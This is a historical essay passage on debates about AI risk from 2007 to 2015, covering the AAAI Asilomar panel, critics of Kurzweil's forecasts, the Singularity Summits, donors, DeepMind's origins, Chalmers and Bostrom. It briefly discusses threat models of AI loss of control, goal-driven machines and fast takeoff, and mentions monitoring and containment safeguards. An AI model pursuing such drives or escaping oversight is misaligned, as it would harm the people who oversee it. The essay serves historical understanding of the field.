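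AI researchers also had a reputation to protect. Yudkowsky wrote that after decades of embarrassing failed promises, the field had a taboo against talking about human-level AI, although its main professional association did convene a panel on long-term risks in 2008. He thought that anyone who worked on Friendly AI seemed to be claiming to have a design powerful enough to need it. He replied that engineers can't invent safety at the last minute and add it to a finished machine, so somebody has to study it before any machine is that powerful.

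Early safety researchers also risked preparing for the wrong kind of AI. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could rewrite itself many times and preserve its goals exactly. He considered neural networks unsuitable because their users can't see how they reach decisions, and he feared that researchers would perfect such methods first and then have to redo thirty years of work to make AI safe. The field did build its most powerful systems from neural networks, so his fear was well founded. But much of the research he proposed applied to a kind of AI that nobody had built. Omohundro's argument has held up better in this respect because it covers any system that pursues goals, whether people code it by hand or train it as a neural network.

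## How AI researchers and other critics responded, 2007 to 2015

In 2009, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), AI researchers' main professional association, reported that it was sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and a loss of control. This was the closest AI researchers came to an official response. Other critics, some of them transhumanists themselves, disputed Kurzweil's dates, the speed of the takeoff or the forecasters' motives.

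### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, commissioned the study in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel had 25 members, most of them well-known AI researchers, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden. David Waltz, who in 1988 had expected human-level hardware in 2017, was also a member. Nobody from the Singularity Institute took part. Under the terms of reference, which mention Good and Vinge, the panel was to consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including machines that surpass human intelligence, and to respond to concerns about losing control of them.

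The members talked by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that they had chosen Asilomar partly for this association, but that the two situations were very different. The biologists had recently paused some of their experiments and urgently needed to deal with a fast-moving field. AI, by contrast, had made steady progress that its own researchers called somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought that the sense of urgency about AI came from non-experts, and Horvitz and Selman gave Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name as an example.

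The panel worked in three subgroups. David McAllester led the subgroup on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. Waltz's group dealt with ethics and law, such as who is liable when an autonomous system does costly and unexpected harm, and what happens when machines appear to care about people but don't. AAAI had named Milind Tambe's group "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but the interim report describes the third subgroup as focused on shorter-term challenges. That subgroup discussed privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, and criminals or hostile governments that might use AI to write better malware or secretly study individuals. The report doesn't estimate when human-level AI might arrive.

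McAllester's group reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" in the group about such an explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The group still saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce surprises. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and work out how likely its different versions were. The group suggested telling people outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

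The press had already given a different impression. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a July 2009 *New York Times* article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

Some of Yudkowsky's readers missed the report when it came out, and one who found it later complained of having seen nothing from the panel that justified its position. The complaint was fair, because the panel recommended sharing its reasons with the public but the interim report gives hardly any. The closest it comes is citing the slow pace of AI research, which is evidence about when human-level AI will arrive but little evidence about how fast superintelligence would follow. Yudkowsky had argued that progress could look slow right up to the threshold. The report also treats the fear of losing control mainly as a product of novels and films, and doesn't mention Yudkowsky or Omohundro, who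 had both published arguments for it by then.

Still, the opinion of 25 experienced researchers is some evidence even without their reasons, and they may have discussed good reasons at Asilomar. Their doubts about an intelligence explosion are also compatible with expecting human-level AI fairly early. In Müller and Bostrom's 2013 survey, the median leading researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by the middle of the century.

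### How researchers' views had changed five years later

About five years after the panel, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of talk slides, that the panelists had wanted careful study but had seen no great urgency. They had felt that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

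Selman thought the main cause was that machines were starting to see and hear. For decades, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the surroundings. Even Stanley, the driverless car that Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once perception worked, researchers could apply the older methods to the real world. He also mentioned larger engineering teams and commercial interest on a scale the field had never seen.

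Selman saw the success of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, as evidence for Moravec's view that hardware sets the pace of AI. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Since data had grown along with computing power, deep learning's success supports Moravec's view only in part. Selman also admitted that the field had not predicted the advance and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. This weakens the panel's reassurance, which relied on the pace of research, because its members could not foresee how that pace would change within five years.

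He still saw large gaps. A person who reads that a ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" knows at once that "it" means the table. He did not know whether machines could learn this kind of common sense.

Researchers also disagreed about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain dangerous experiments in secure laboratories, but Selman thought it would be much harder to restrict technologies such as face recognition, which already existed, or autonomous systems, which driverless cars need. He preferred to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate programs that monitor it. Although Selman had co-chaired the panel that found no urgency in the matter, he used Yudkowsky's term for this approach, listing it under "Friendly AI by design" with a credit to the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

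Selman gave his impression of his colleagues' views, not the results of a survey. Markoff (2016) reported in the *New York Times* that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion. Both accounts can be true, because Selman's colleagues could increasingly think that human-level AI and more capable machines were approaching without believing that the machines would improve themselves explosively.

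### Kelly's objection to a fast takeoff

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, was less sceptical than the panel about superhuman AI, and his objection to a fast takeoff was more specific. In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008) thought it very possible that a machine smarter than people would emerge by 2045 or long before, probably from Google, but he said that "not much" would happen the next day.

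Kelly was responding to a scenario on the Singularity Institute's website, much like the one in Yudkowsky's chapter, in which an AI learns to design proteins within hours and receives the parts of a nanotechnological device two days later. He called the scenario's underlying assumption, that intelligence alone can solve problems, "thinkism". He argued that nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A computer can speed up a simulation of a cell, but somebody still has to check the simulation against real cells, which don't grow any faster.

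Suppose a cure requires twenty experiments of six months each, done one after another, with six months of thought after each. People would need twenty years, and a machine that thinks instantly would still need ten. But a better scientist also chooses better experiments. If the machine could learn as much from four experiments as people would from twenty, it would need only two years, or less if it could run some of them at the same time. Kelly's argument limits what faster thinking can achieve. It applies much less to better thinking, though he granted that a superhuman AI would ask questions no human would ask.

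Later work on protein folding, one of the problems in the scenario, gave some support to both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins with nearly the accuracy of laboratory measurements and in far less time. It had learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had spent decades measuring.

Kelly chose his examples from medicine and physics, where experiments are slow. An AI that improves its own software can run its experiments on a computer, so his objection is weaker against the part of the takeoff that Yudkowsky considered most important. A machine also wouldn't have to cure ageing to be dangerous. Kelly's argument supports the claim that nanotechnology and immortality won't arrive within days, but not his conclusion that "you can relax". *Think Twice*, a singularitarian's reply to him, argued that superintelligence would still be a fairly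 big deal.

### Allen, Kurzweil and the "complexity brake"

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, disputed the date instead. He had founded a large institute for brain research, so he had some idea of how hard the subject was. His article with the computer scientist Mark Greaves appeared in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, in the week of that year's Singularity Summit in New York, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, accepted that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to be "a very long time coming". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks the argument down roughly as follows:

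1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch.
3. To understand the brain by 2045, neuroscientists would have to speed up enormously, and they show no sign of doing so.
4. To duplicate a brain, they would need to know how its parts behave as well as how they are arranged, and they know little about this.
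5. AI researchers seem far from creating an equivalent from scratch, and their progress isn't exponential either.

The last three steps rest on what Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need, and the more they have to revise and extend their theories. Kurzweil's equations assume that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, and the complexity brake is a reason to expect it to grow more slowly.

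A brake on progress doesn't by itself give a date. Suppose each new level of understanding takes twice as much work as the last, while the amount of research done each year doubles every ten years. Scientists would then gain about one level a decade, or three or four between 2011 and 2045, which is enough if three levels remain but far too few if thirty do. AI Impacts makes a similar criticism. Allen and Greaves describe progress as slow and the distance as long, but they don't measure the two in comparable terms, so nobody can tell whether researchers will cover that distance by a particular year.

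Kurzweil replied a week later in the same magazine with *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, because the article cites only the 2001 essay. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes the reply at length. Allen and Greaves had objected that the law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law and that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil answered that the laws of thermodynamics also emerge from large numbers of unpredictable events. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably, and he thought the same holds for individual research projects and technology as a whole.

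The comparison is weak because a gas has far more molecules than a field has research projects. The random fluctuations of *N* independent things, relative to their total, shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*. They are less than one part in a hundred billion for the molecules in a litre of air, but about 10 per cent for a hundred research projects. Research projects also share funders, ideas and fashions, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Kurzweil had better evidence in the history of computing, where engineers had repeatedly moved to a new technology as the old one reached its limits. But that evidence concerns hardware, and Allen and Greaves were mainly worried about software.

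On the brain, Kurzweil argued from the genome. Allen and Greaves had written that every structure and neural circuit is unique. If that were so, Kurzweil replied, the brain's design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to describe. A rough calculation supports the figure:

10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits to say which of 10¹¹ neurons each one leads to ≈ 460 trillion bytes

Kurzweil estimated that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, roughly ten million times less than the brain contains. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, including about a billion pattern recognisers in the cortex. The rest of its information, he argued, comes from experience, which a machine could also acquire.

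This is a strong argument against the claim that every circuit has its own separate design, but a weaker argument that people will find the design soon. A short program can be extremely hard to understand or discover, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find this one. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* argued that Allen was more realistic, and that Kurzweil reasoned as though past success at hard problems guaranteed success at all future ones.

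Cannon (2011) answered in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. This challenges the fourth step only if a scan records everything that affects how a neuron behaves. The fifth step has held up worst, because the companies that built the most capable later systems trained them from data without waiting for a theory of the brain. Kurzweil was partly mistaken in the same way, because he too had expected brain research to guide AI development.

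Many LessWrong readers had no stake in the dispute about 2045 because they did not believe Kurzweil's forecast. When Allen's article was posted there under the title *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a commenter objected to the word "schedule", saying that few people on the site believed in Kurzweil's. That year's survey of the site's readers supports the commenter's claim.

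### IEEE Spectrum and the question of consciousness

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted a special issue to the Singularity. Glenn Zorpette's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, repeated the nickname "rapture of the geeks". He mainly attacked the version in which people upload their minds and live forever, arguing partly that "we all know it's wrong". But he also considered the brain a very odd and powerful computer, and thought people would eventually recreate its functions, including consciousness, in a machine. He therefore disagreed with Kurzweil largely about whether this would take 25 years or several centuries.

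The contributors were more varied than the introduction suggests. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks were confident that a machine would one day be conscious, but they doubted that people then alive would be able to upload themselves. In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, Brooks (2008) argued that powerful AI would evolve alongside people instead of emerging from a sudden "big bang". In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) attacked the habit of following exponential growth to its logical conclusion. The article's subtitle calls the story of the Singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Richard Jones, who worked on nanotechnology, wrote about that field, Hanson wrote about economics, and Vinge wrote the closing piece.

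The science writer John Horgan wrote IEEE Spectrum's article on the brain, *The Consciousness Conundrum*. He noted that singularity enthusiasts tend to be computer specialists, such as Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil, and thought they were intoxicated by Moore's law. He and the neuroscientists agreed that science knew almost nothing about how the brain produces consciousness.

That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to upload a mind and wake up inside a computer, but it matters much less for the arguments about superhuman AI. Good's argument requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and Omohundro's requires one that pursues goals. Neither requires the machine to feel anything. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, a sceptical column about the Singularity, asks whether IBM's Watson felt proud of having won *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson presumably didn't, but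 its victory did not depend on feeling anything.

### Critics in and around the transhumanist movement

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric and often wrote about transhumanists, objected to their politics and to what he called their "superlative" way of talking. In October 2007, a reader who signed as "Utilitarian" listed ten claims that Carrico seemed to be making, and answered them, in a comment on his post *The Superlative Summary* (2007). On this reading, Carrico thought that words like "immortality" and "post-scarcity" referred to things that would probably never exist, and that nanotechnology enthusiasts neglected politics when they predicted who would benefit. He also thought transhumanists paid too little attention to mainstream scientists' doubts about AI and life extension, and that the movement had inherited a dogmatic libertarianism from the Extropians.

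Utilitarian accepted much of this criticism. They agreed that Goertzel and Voss had made extreme claims for years and been visibly wrong, and said that their own estimates for AI were already more cautious than those of many transhumanists. But they suspected that part of the complaint about politics was that transhumanists didn't share Carrico's. They also wanted to separate disagreements about technology from disagreements about values. A libertarian and a socialist can disagree about who should own a superhuman machine and still make the same forecast of when it will arrive.

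Another commenter recalled that someone close to the Singularity Institute once criticized himself on a mailing list for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI, and that nobody on the list seemed to find this outrageous. Utilitarian agreed that an amateur had close to zero chance of succeeding over a holiday, and thought that even a serious project would need extraordinary talent. The story is only a recollection, but it suggests that some people in that circle believed AI was near.

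Jamais Cascio, a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, wrote in the announcement of a 2009 talk that leading Singularity proponents described the future in a language "devoid of politics and culture". He counted politics and culture among the factors most likely to shape an intelligence explosion, and thought that leaving them out was potentially dangerous. Mike Treder, a colleague at the institute who quoted the announcement, agreed. Because companies and governments shape new technologies through arguments over money, rules and acceptable uses, he wanted the institute to promote principles for guiding those technologies rather than make predictions.

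Their advice depends on a forecast too. Governments can steer AI through ordinary politics if it develops over decades, but not if a machine goes from unimpressive to overwhelming in a week. Even then, politics would affect who built the machine and how carefully. Principles also aren't enough for a government to decide how much to spend on preparing for AI rather than for pandemics. The government also needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is and how soon it might come.

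Hughes, who had helped to found the same institute, wrote a chapter on singularitarianism for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which also contains Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. He described singularitarianism as a kind of millennialism, the expectation that a great upheaval will soon replace the present world with a far better one. He classed the Singularity Institute as "messianic" because a small, almost monastic group hoped to build a machine that would save humanity from other machines, a hope he considered magical thinking. He also argued that most singularitarians believed wars, bans or incompetence could not stop technological progress. People who believe this see little use for public policy, which he thought helped to explain why the idea appealed to libertarians.

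The point about inevitability fits Kurzweil better than Yudkowsky, who thought the result depended on what a few programmers did and could easily be extinction. Hughes was right that Yudkowsky put more faith in a small technical team than in legislation, but Yudkowsky did so because he was planning for a single AI that overtakes everything else, not because of a messianic belief. Someone who rejects that premise, as Hughes did when he called a hard takeoff unlikely, should also reject the strategy.

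### What the charge of religion can show

In *IEEE Spectrum*, Horgan called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and quoted the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds". Some transhumanists welcomed the resemblance to religion. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which Cannon helped to found, has compared the Singularity with the Millennium and the end of ageing with the transfiguration of the body. Most members of the movement were secular, though. In Hughes's 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, more than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention.

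The best evidence about motives concerns Kurzweil. Kelly, who admired him, wrote that Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living to 2045, when he would be 97 and superhuman machines might cure death. Zorpette found it suspicious that believers expected such machines soon enough to save their own lives, a pattern Kelly had named the Maes–Garreau law. Yudkowsky had also hoped in 2000 that superintelligence would arrive in time for his grandparents. Such hopes are a good reason to suspect someone of choosing convenient assumptions. They explain less about people who expected the machines to kill everyone, although religions also have frightening prophecies.

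Someone might give superhuman AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2045, then hear an inventor predict it. If the inventor would be twice as likely to predict it if it were true, the estimate should rise to 33 per cent. If it then emerges that he longs to live forever and would have made the prediction either way, the estimate should return to 20 per cent. It should not fall lower, because such a prediction is no evidence against the event. His motive is a reason to disregard his prediction, but it has no bearing on whether the arguments are sound. Anyone can check Moravec's arithmetic about the retina without knowing what he hoped for, and the truth of Cannon's claim about brain scans depends on neurons, whatever he believes about the Millennium.

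The religious comparison does bear on whether the forecasts are true, because people have wrongly announced the imminent transformation of the world many times. That is a reason to start with a low estimate of their probability, but how low depends on which earlier predictions they are compared with. In a 1914 novel, H. G. Wells described atomic bombs that destroy the world's cities and lead to a better civilisation. The story resembles a prophecy, but Wells, unlike most prophets, was drawing on recent discoveries about radioactivity, and physicists built atomic bombs 31 years later. Whether Kurzweil or Yudkowsky had as good a basis depends on their arguments about computing power and self-improvement.

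Utilitarian had made much the same reply to Carrico, arguing that one can find similar parallels in environmentalism or socialism, so there is no way to avoid examining the substance. The other commenter answered that people inside the movement could not do this impartially because the movement was a cult, which he defined as a group whose leader nobody may challenge. That description fits the record badly. Hanson argued with Yudkowsky in public for weeks. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil worshipped graphs, and he gave up his own belief that superintelligence would automatically be good, which had been the most comforting part of his outlook.

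Sceptics also have feelings about the future. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson contrasts Kurzweil's account of steady progress with his own view of history as a few fragile victories amid "malice, stupidity, and greed". He admits that emotion and experience influence his view as much as they influence Kurzweil's. The AAAI panelists belonged to a field whose early promises had proved embarrassing and which had little to gain from a public scare about its research.

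## How the ideas reached funders, laboratories and universities, and the dispute over that inheritance

Between 2006 and 2014, arguments that transhumanists had worked out on email lists reached investors, AI companies and philosophy journals. A fairly small group spread them through an annual conference, two blogs, an institute at Oxford and donations from a few rich technologists. Critics and supporters still argue over how much that group influenced today's AI safety research, partly because some critics think that influence discredits the field.

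### The Singularity Summits

The first Singularity Summit met at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, an announcement on the Extropians' mailing list, named Bostrom, Drexler, More and Yudkowsky among the speakers, along with people from outside the movement such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory.

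MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a later page that lists the talks from every year, credits the Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel with founding the conference. But in 2006, when a blogger called the Institute the principal force behind the event in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, its director, Tyler Emerson, replied that this was only partly accurate because Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program had organised the event.

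Three days before the first Singularity Summit, Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that none of the speakers seemed likely to call for government regulation of AI. He wrote that Yudkowsky was clear about the dangers but contemptuous of regulation, and apparently meant to build a friendly AI before governments could react. Hibbard suggested inviting James Hughes, who spoke the following year. Hughes proposed that if AIs are as dangerous as nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own them.

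The Institute ran the 2007 Summit in San Francisco and charged only $50 to attract a large audience. Emerson (2007) wrote in the press release, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, that people had "temporary but powerful leverage" over how advanced AI would turn out. About 600 people came, according to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), a report for the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

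Several speakers predicted that AI would arrive soon. Kurzweil repeated by video link that it would arrive before 2030, Voss expected it in less than ten years, and Goertzel called his talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try".

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress was accelerating in general. He noted that the world economy had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century, doubling about every 44 years, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil replied that he was mostly talking about information technology, and that economic statistics ignore how much better products have become. An Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, while a new and far more capable iMac cost $1,149. Kurzweil was right about the statistics, but narrowing his claim to information technology was a considerable concession, because in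 2001 he had claimed that the rate of progress as a whole doubles every decade.

The audience also heard much of the case for AI safety. Omohundro described his account of AI drives six months before he presented it at the first AGI conference. Yudkowsky asked people to imagine which values the ancient Greeks would have built into an AI, since such a machine might have prevented the abolition of slavery. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on machine ethics, wanted AIs to have something like a conscience and developers to publish their code so that outsiders could inspect it. Bailey was sceptical of much that he heard, but he doubted that anyone could permanently stop people from building AIs in secret. If no one could, he wrote, everyone should hope that the Institute builds a friendly one first.

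By 2009 the Summit had moved to New York, where more than 800 people attended and a weekend ticket cost $498. Myers's (2009) *Forbes* article, *Machine Intelligence*, contrasted Kurzweil's date of 2029 with the 40 to 100 years that others expected. Myers met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because they considered the Singularity vital to their long-term investments. She also quoted Ariel Rabkin, a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science who had stayed away, as saying that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity. One student's impression is weak evidence, but it fits the AAAI panel's lack of interest that year. The Summits seem to have won over investors and journalists sooner than AI researchers.

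The later programmes were also much less about AI. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute spoke on how people predict AI, and Vinge spoke on the fear of first movers. Other speakers covered genomics, viruses and the history of violence.

### Thiel and the donors who followed

Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, was the Institute's first famous donor. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he offered in the winter of 2005–06 to match other people's donations up to $100,000, and he joined the board of advisers in February 2006. Yudkowsky had once estimated that he would need the same amount to start the organisation. Thiel's reputation may have helped the Institute as much as his money did, and Fight Aging! remarked that his support gave it great cachet "in monied circles".

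Thiel's reason for giving doesn't seem to have been that he expected AI very soon. In the press release for the 2007 Summit, he said people had long predicted that AI was just around the corner, but it was taking longer than many of them had thought. He still believed that anyone who saw nothing important happening was living in a fantasy. Two years later, he told the audience in New York that the Singularity was the most important economic, political and technological question.

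Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, was the next funder. In the winter of 2010–11, he and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts to the Institute up to $125,000. In 2011 Tallinn discussed the Institute at length with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their first phone call.

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong, which questioned whether the Institute could produce anything useful. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, which had given the Institute more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. This was nearly 150 times what Thiel had offered in his first matching campaign. The largest sums therefore came through a critic, after years of argument, and from people who had started from charity rather than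 transhumanism.

### Two blogs, an Oxford institute and the AGI conferences

Hanson launched *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily before founding LessWrong in February 2009. Both blogs were largely about how to reason well, so a reader could come for the essays on cognitive bias and only later meet the argument about superintelligence. The *Timeline* reports that many people in the Institute's visiting fellows programme had first heard of it through LessWrong. At least four of the Institute's major donors in 2013 had first heard of it through Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction.

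The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, brought the subject into a university. Its staff were on good terms with the Summit's organisers, and Bostrom, Sandberg and Armstrong all spoke there. Bostrom had wanted since 1998 to turn transhumanism into an academic discipline, but at Oxford he mostly wrote about existential risk, which philosophers could take seriously without sharing the transhumanist wish to live forever.

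People who wanted to build general AI heard the arguments for caution at the AGI conferences. Goertzel, one of the main organisers, was also the Singularity Institute's director of research from 2007. In 2008 the Institute helped pay for OpenCog, his open-source project to build an AGI, even though it considered a careless AGI project the greatest danger in the world. Goertzel's work at the Institute ended in 2010.

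The arguments had also entered the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Norvig. The third edition, published in December 2009, was the first to mention Yudkowsky and Friendly AI. Norvig and Yudkowsky had been on the programme of the same event two years earlier.

### How DeepMind's founders met these circles

The clearest record of contact between these circles and a major AI company is the programme of the August 2010 Summit in San Francisco. Demis Hassabis spoke about combining neuroscience with machine learning as a new approach to AGI. Shane Legg spoke about universal measures of intelligence and joined a panel with Yudkowsky and Goertzel. Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind the same year.

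Legg had known these people for longer. He had worked for one of Goertzel's companies about ten years earlier, and Goertzel credits him with suggesting the term "artificial general intelligence". In 2011 Legg answered Alexander Kruel's questions on LessWrong and ranked AI as the century's top risk, slightly ahead of an engineered disease.

In a 2023 interview, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg traced his beliefs about AGI to Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read in about 2001. The book persuaded him that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially for decades. Hassabis has told interviewers that he and his co-founders saw the Singularity Summit as a way to reach Thiel, and that he won Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess rather than his company. Thiel's venture fund became one of DeepMind's first investors.

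The programme confirms that Hassabis and Legg were there, but it doesn't list a talk by Thiel that year. The only evidence for the conversation is therefore memory, and people tend to embellish stories about how they won over an investor. Legg's account is easier to believe because he published a forecast of 2028 on his blog in 2009, before he had a famous company whose origins he had to explain.

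These links show that the movement helped DeepMind find funding and gave at least one founder his sense of when AI might arrive, but not that it supplied DeepMind's methods. Those came from neuroscience and reinforcement learning, as the title of Hassabis's talk suggests.

### Chalmers brings the argument to philosophers

David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the 2009 Summit and published his paper on the Singularity the next year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He thought academics had neglected an argument that deserved attention, and he rewrote it so that they could see exactly where to attack it. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

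1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something prevents it.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it.

Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He listed the much earlier dates predicted by Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, but said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years. He put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over half. Allen's objection to 2045 therefore doesn't apply to Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion, which doesn't rely on those earlier dates.

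The third step needs an assumption that Good left implicit and Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. Under this assumption, a machine more intelligent than its makers must be proportionately better than they were at designing intelligent machines. If the gain in intelligence instead halved with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines would never be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who built the first one.

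He also allowed that people might decide to stop, or that a disaster might stop them, and he discussed testing an AI inside a simulated world that no information could leak into. The journal published more than twenty responses in 2012.

That year Springer also published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book of more than 400 pages in which four academic editors collected essays on the intelligence explosion and critical commentaries on them. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote a chapter for the Institute. Other contributors included the biologist Dennis Bray, Goertzel and the brain emulation researcher Randal Koene, who had all spoken at the Summits. The editors also recruited Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher and Turing scholar who was sceptical of the whole idea of an intelligence explosion. The book printed objections alongside the movement's claims, which had rarely been challenged at the Summits.

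### Why the Singularity Institute changed its name

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. As part of the deal, the Institute agreed to give up its own name. MIRI (2013) explained in January that the two organisations wanted to avoid "brand confusion".

The sale also suited the Institute's plans. Muehlhauser wrote in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that its community of supporters was now large enough to provide qualified researchers, if the Institute could afford to hire them. He declared the mission "Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The website that followed in February reflected the same move away from what MIRI (2013) called "movement-building".

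The Institute deliberately chose a dull new name. According to MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013), researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". Some people suspected at the time that the Institute mainly wanted to drop the word "Singularity" because it was embarrassing. The sale is enough to explain why it needed a new name, but the researchers' comments help to explain why it chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" rather than something closer to the old one. To a computer scientist in 2013, "Singularity" probably suggested Kurzweil, whose forecasts many of the Institute's supporters did not accept.

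### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a much larger audience. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, and Musk donated $10 million for AI safety research, including $1.5 million for a centre led by Bostrom. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Miles Brundage called the book clearer and more rigorous than anything before it. Brundage was then at Arizona State University and later worked on policy at OpenAI.

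Much of the content was familiar from earlier debates. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" is close to Omohundro's argument about drives. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a view Yudkowsky had reached in the early 2000s. Brundage notes that Bostrom also borrowed Yudkowsky's point about the village idiot and Einstein.

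Bostrom put the speed of takeoff into a simple formula:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. At some "crossover point" the system contributes most of the effort. If recalcitrance stays the same after that, intelligence grows exponentially, because each gain adds to the effort. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and growth is steady.

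Nobody knew which case was right, and Brundage collected three reasons for doubt. Hanson still saw no single place where a project could improve "intelligence", which he considered a name for many separate skills. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, suggested that increasing intelligence might become exponentially harder, which could also explain why whales are not superintelligent despite their large brains.

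Bostrom thought there was a fairly sizeable chance of human-level AI by the middle of the century, and a smaller chance that it would come much sooner or much later. His argument did not rely on an early date. Brundage complained that many newspaper columnists had tried to refute Bostrom's book by listing what AI could not yet do, and so had missed its case for starting safety work early.

The donations and invitations show that the old circle and the new institutions overlapped closely. Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had both spoken at the 2011 Summit, helped to found the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The institute distributed Musk's money. In January 2015 it held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, and according to the *Timeline*, MIRI helped to organise it.

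### The TESCREAL argument

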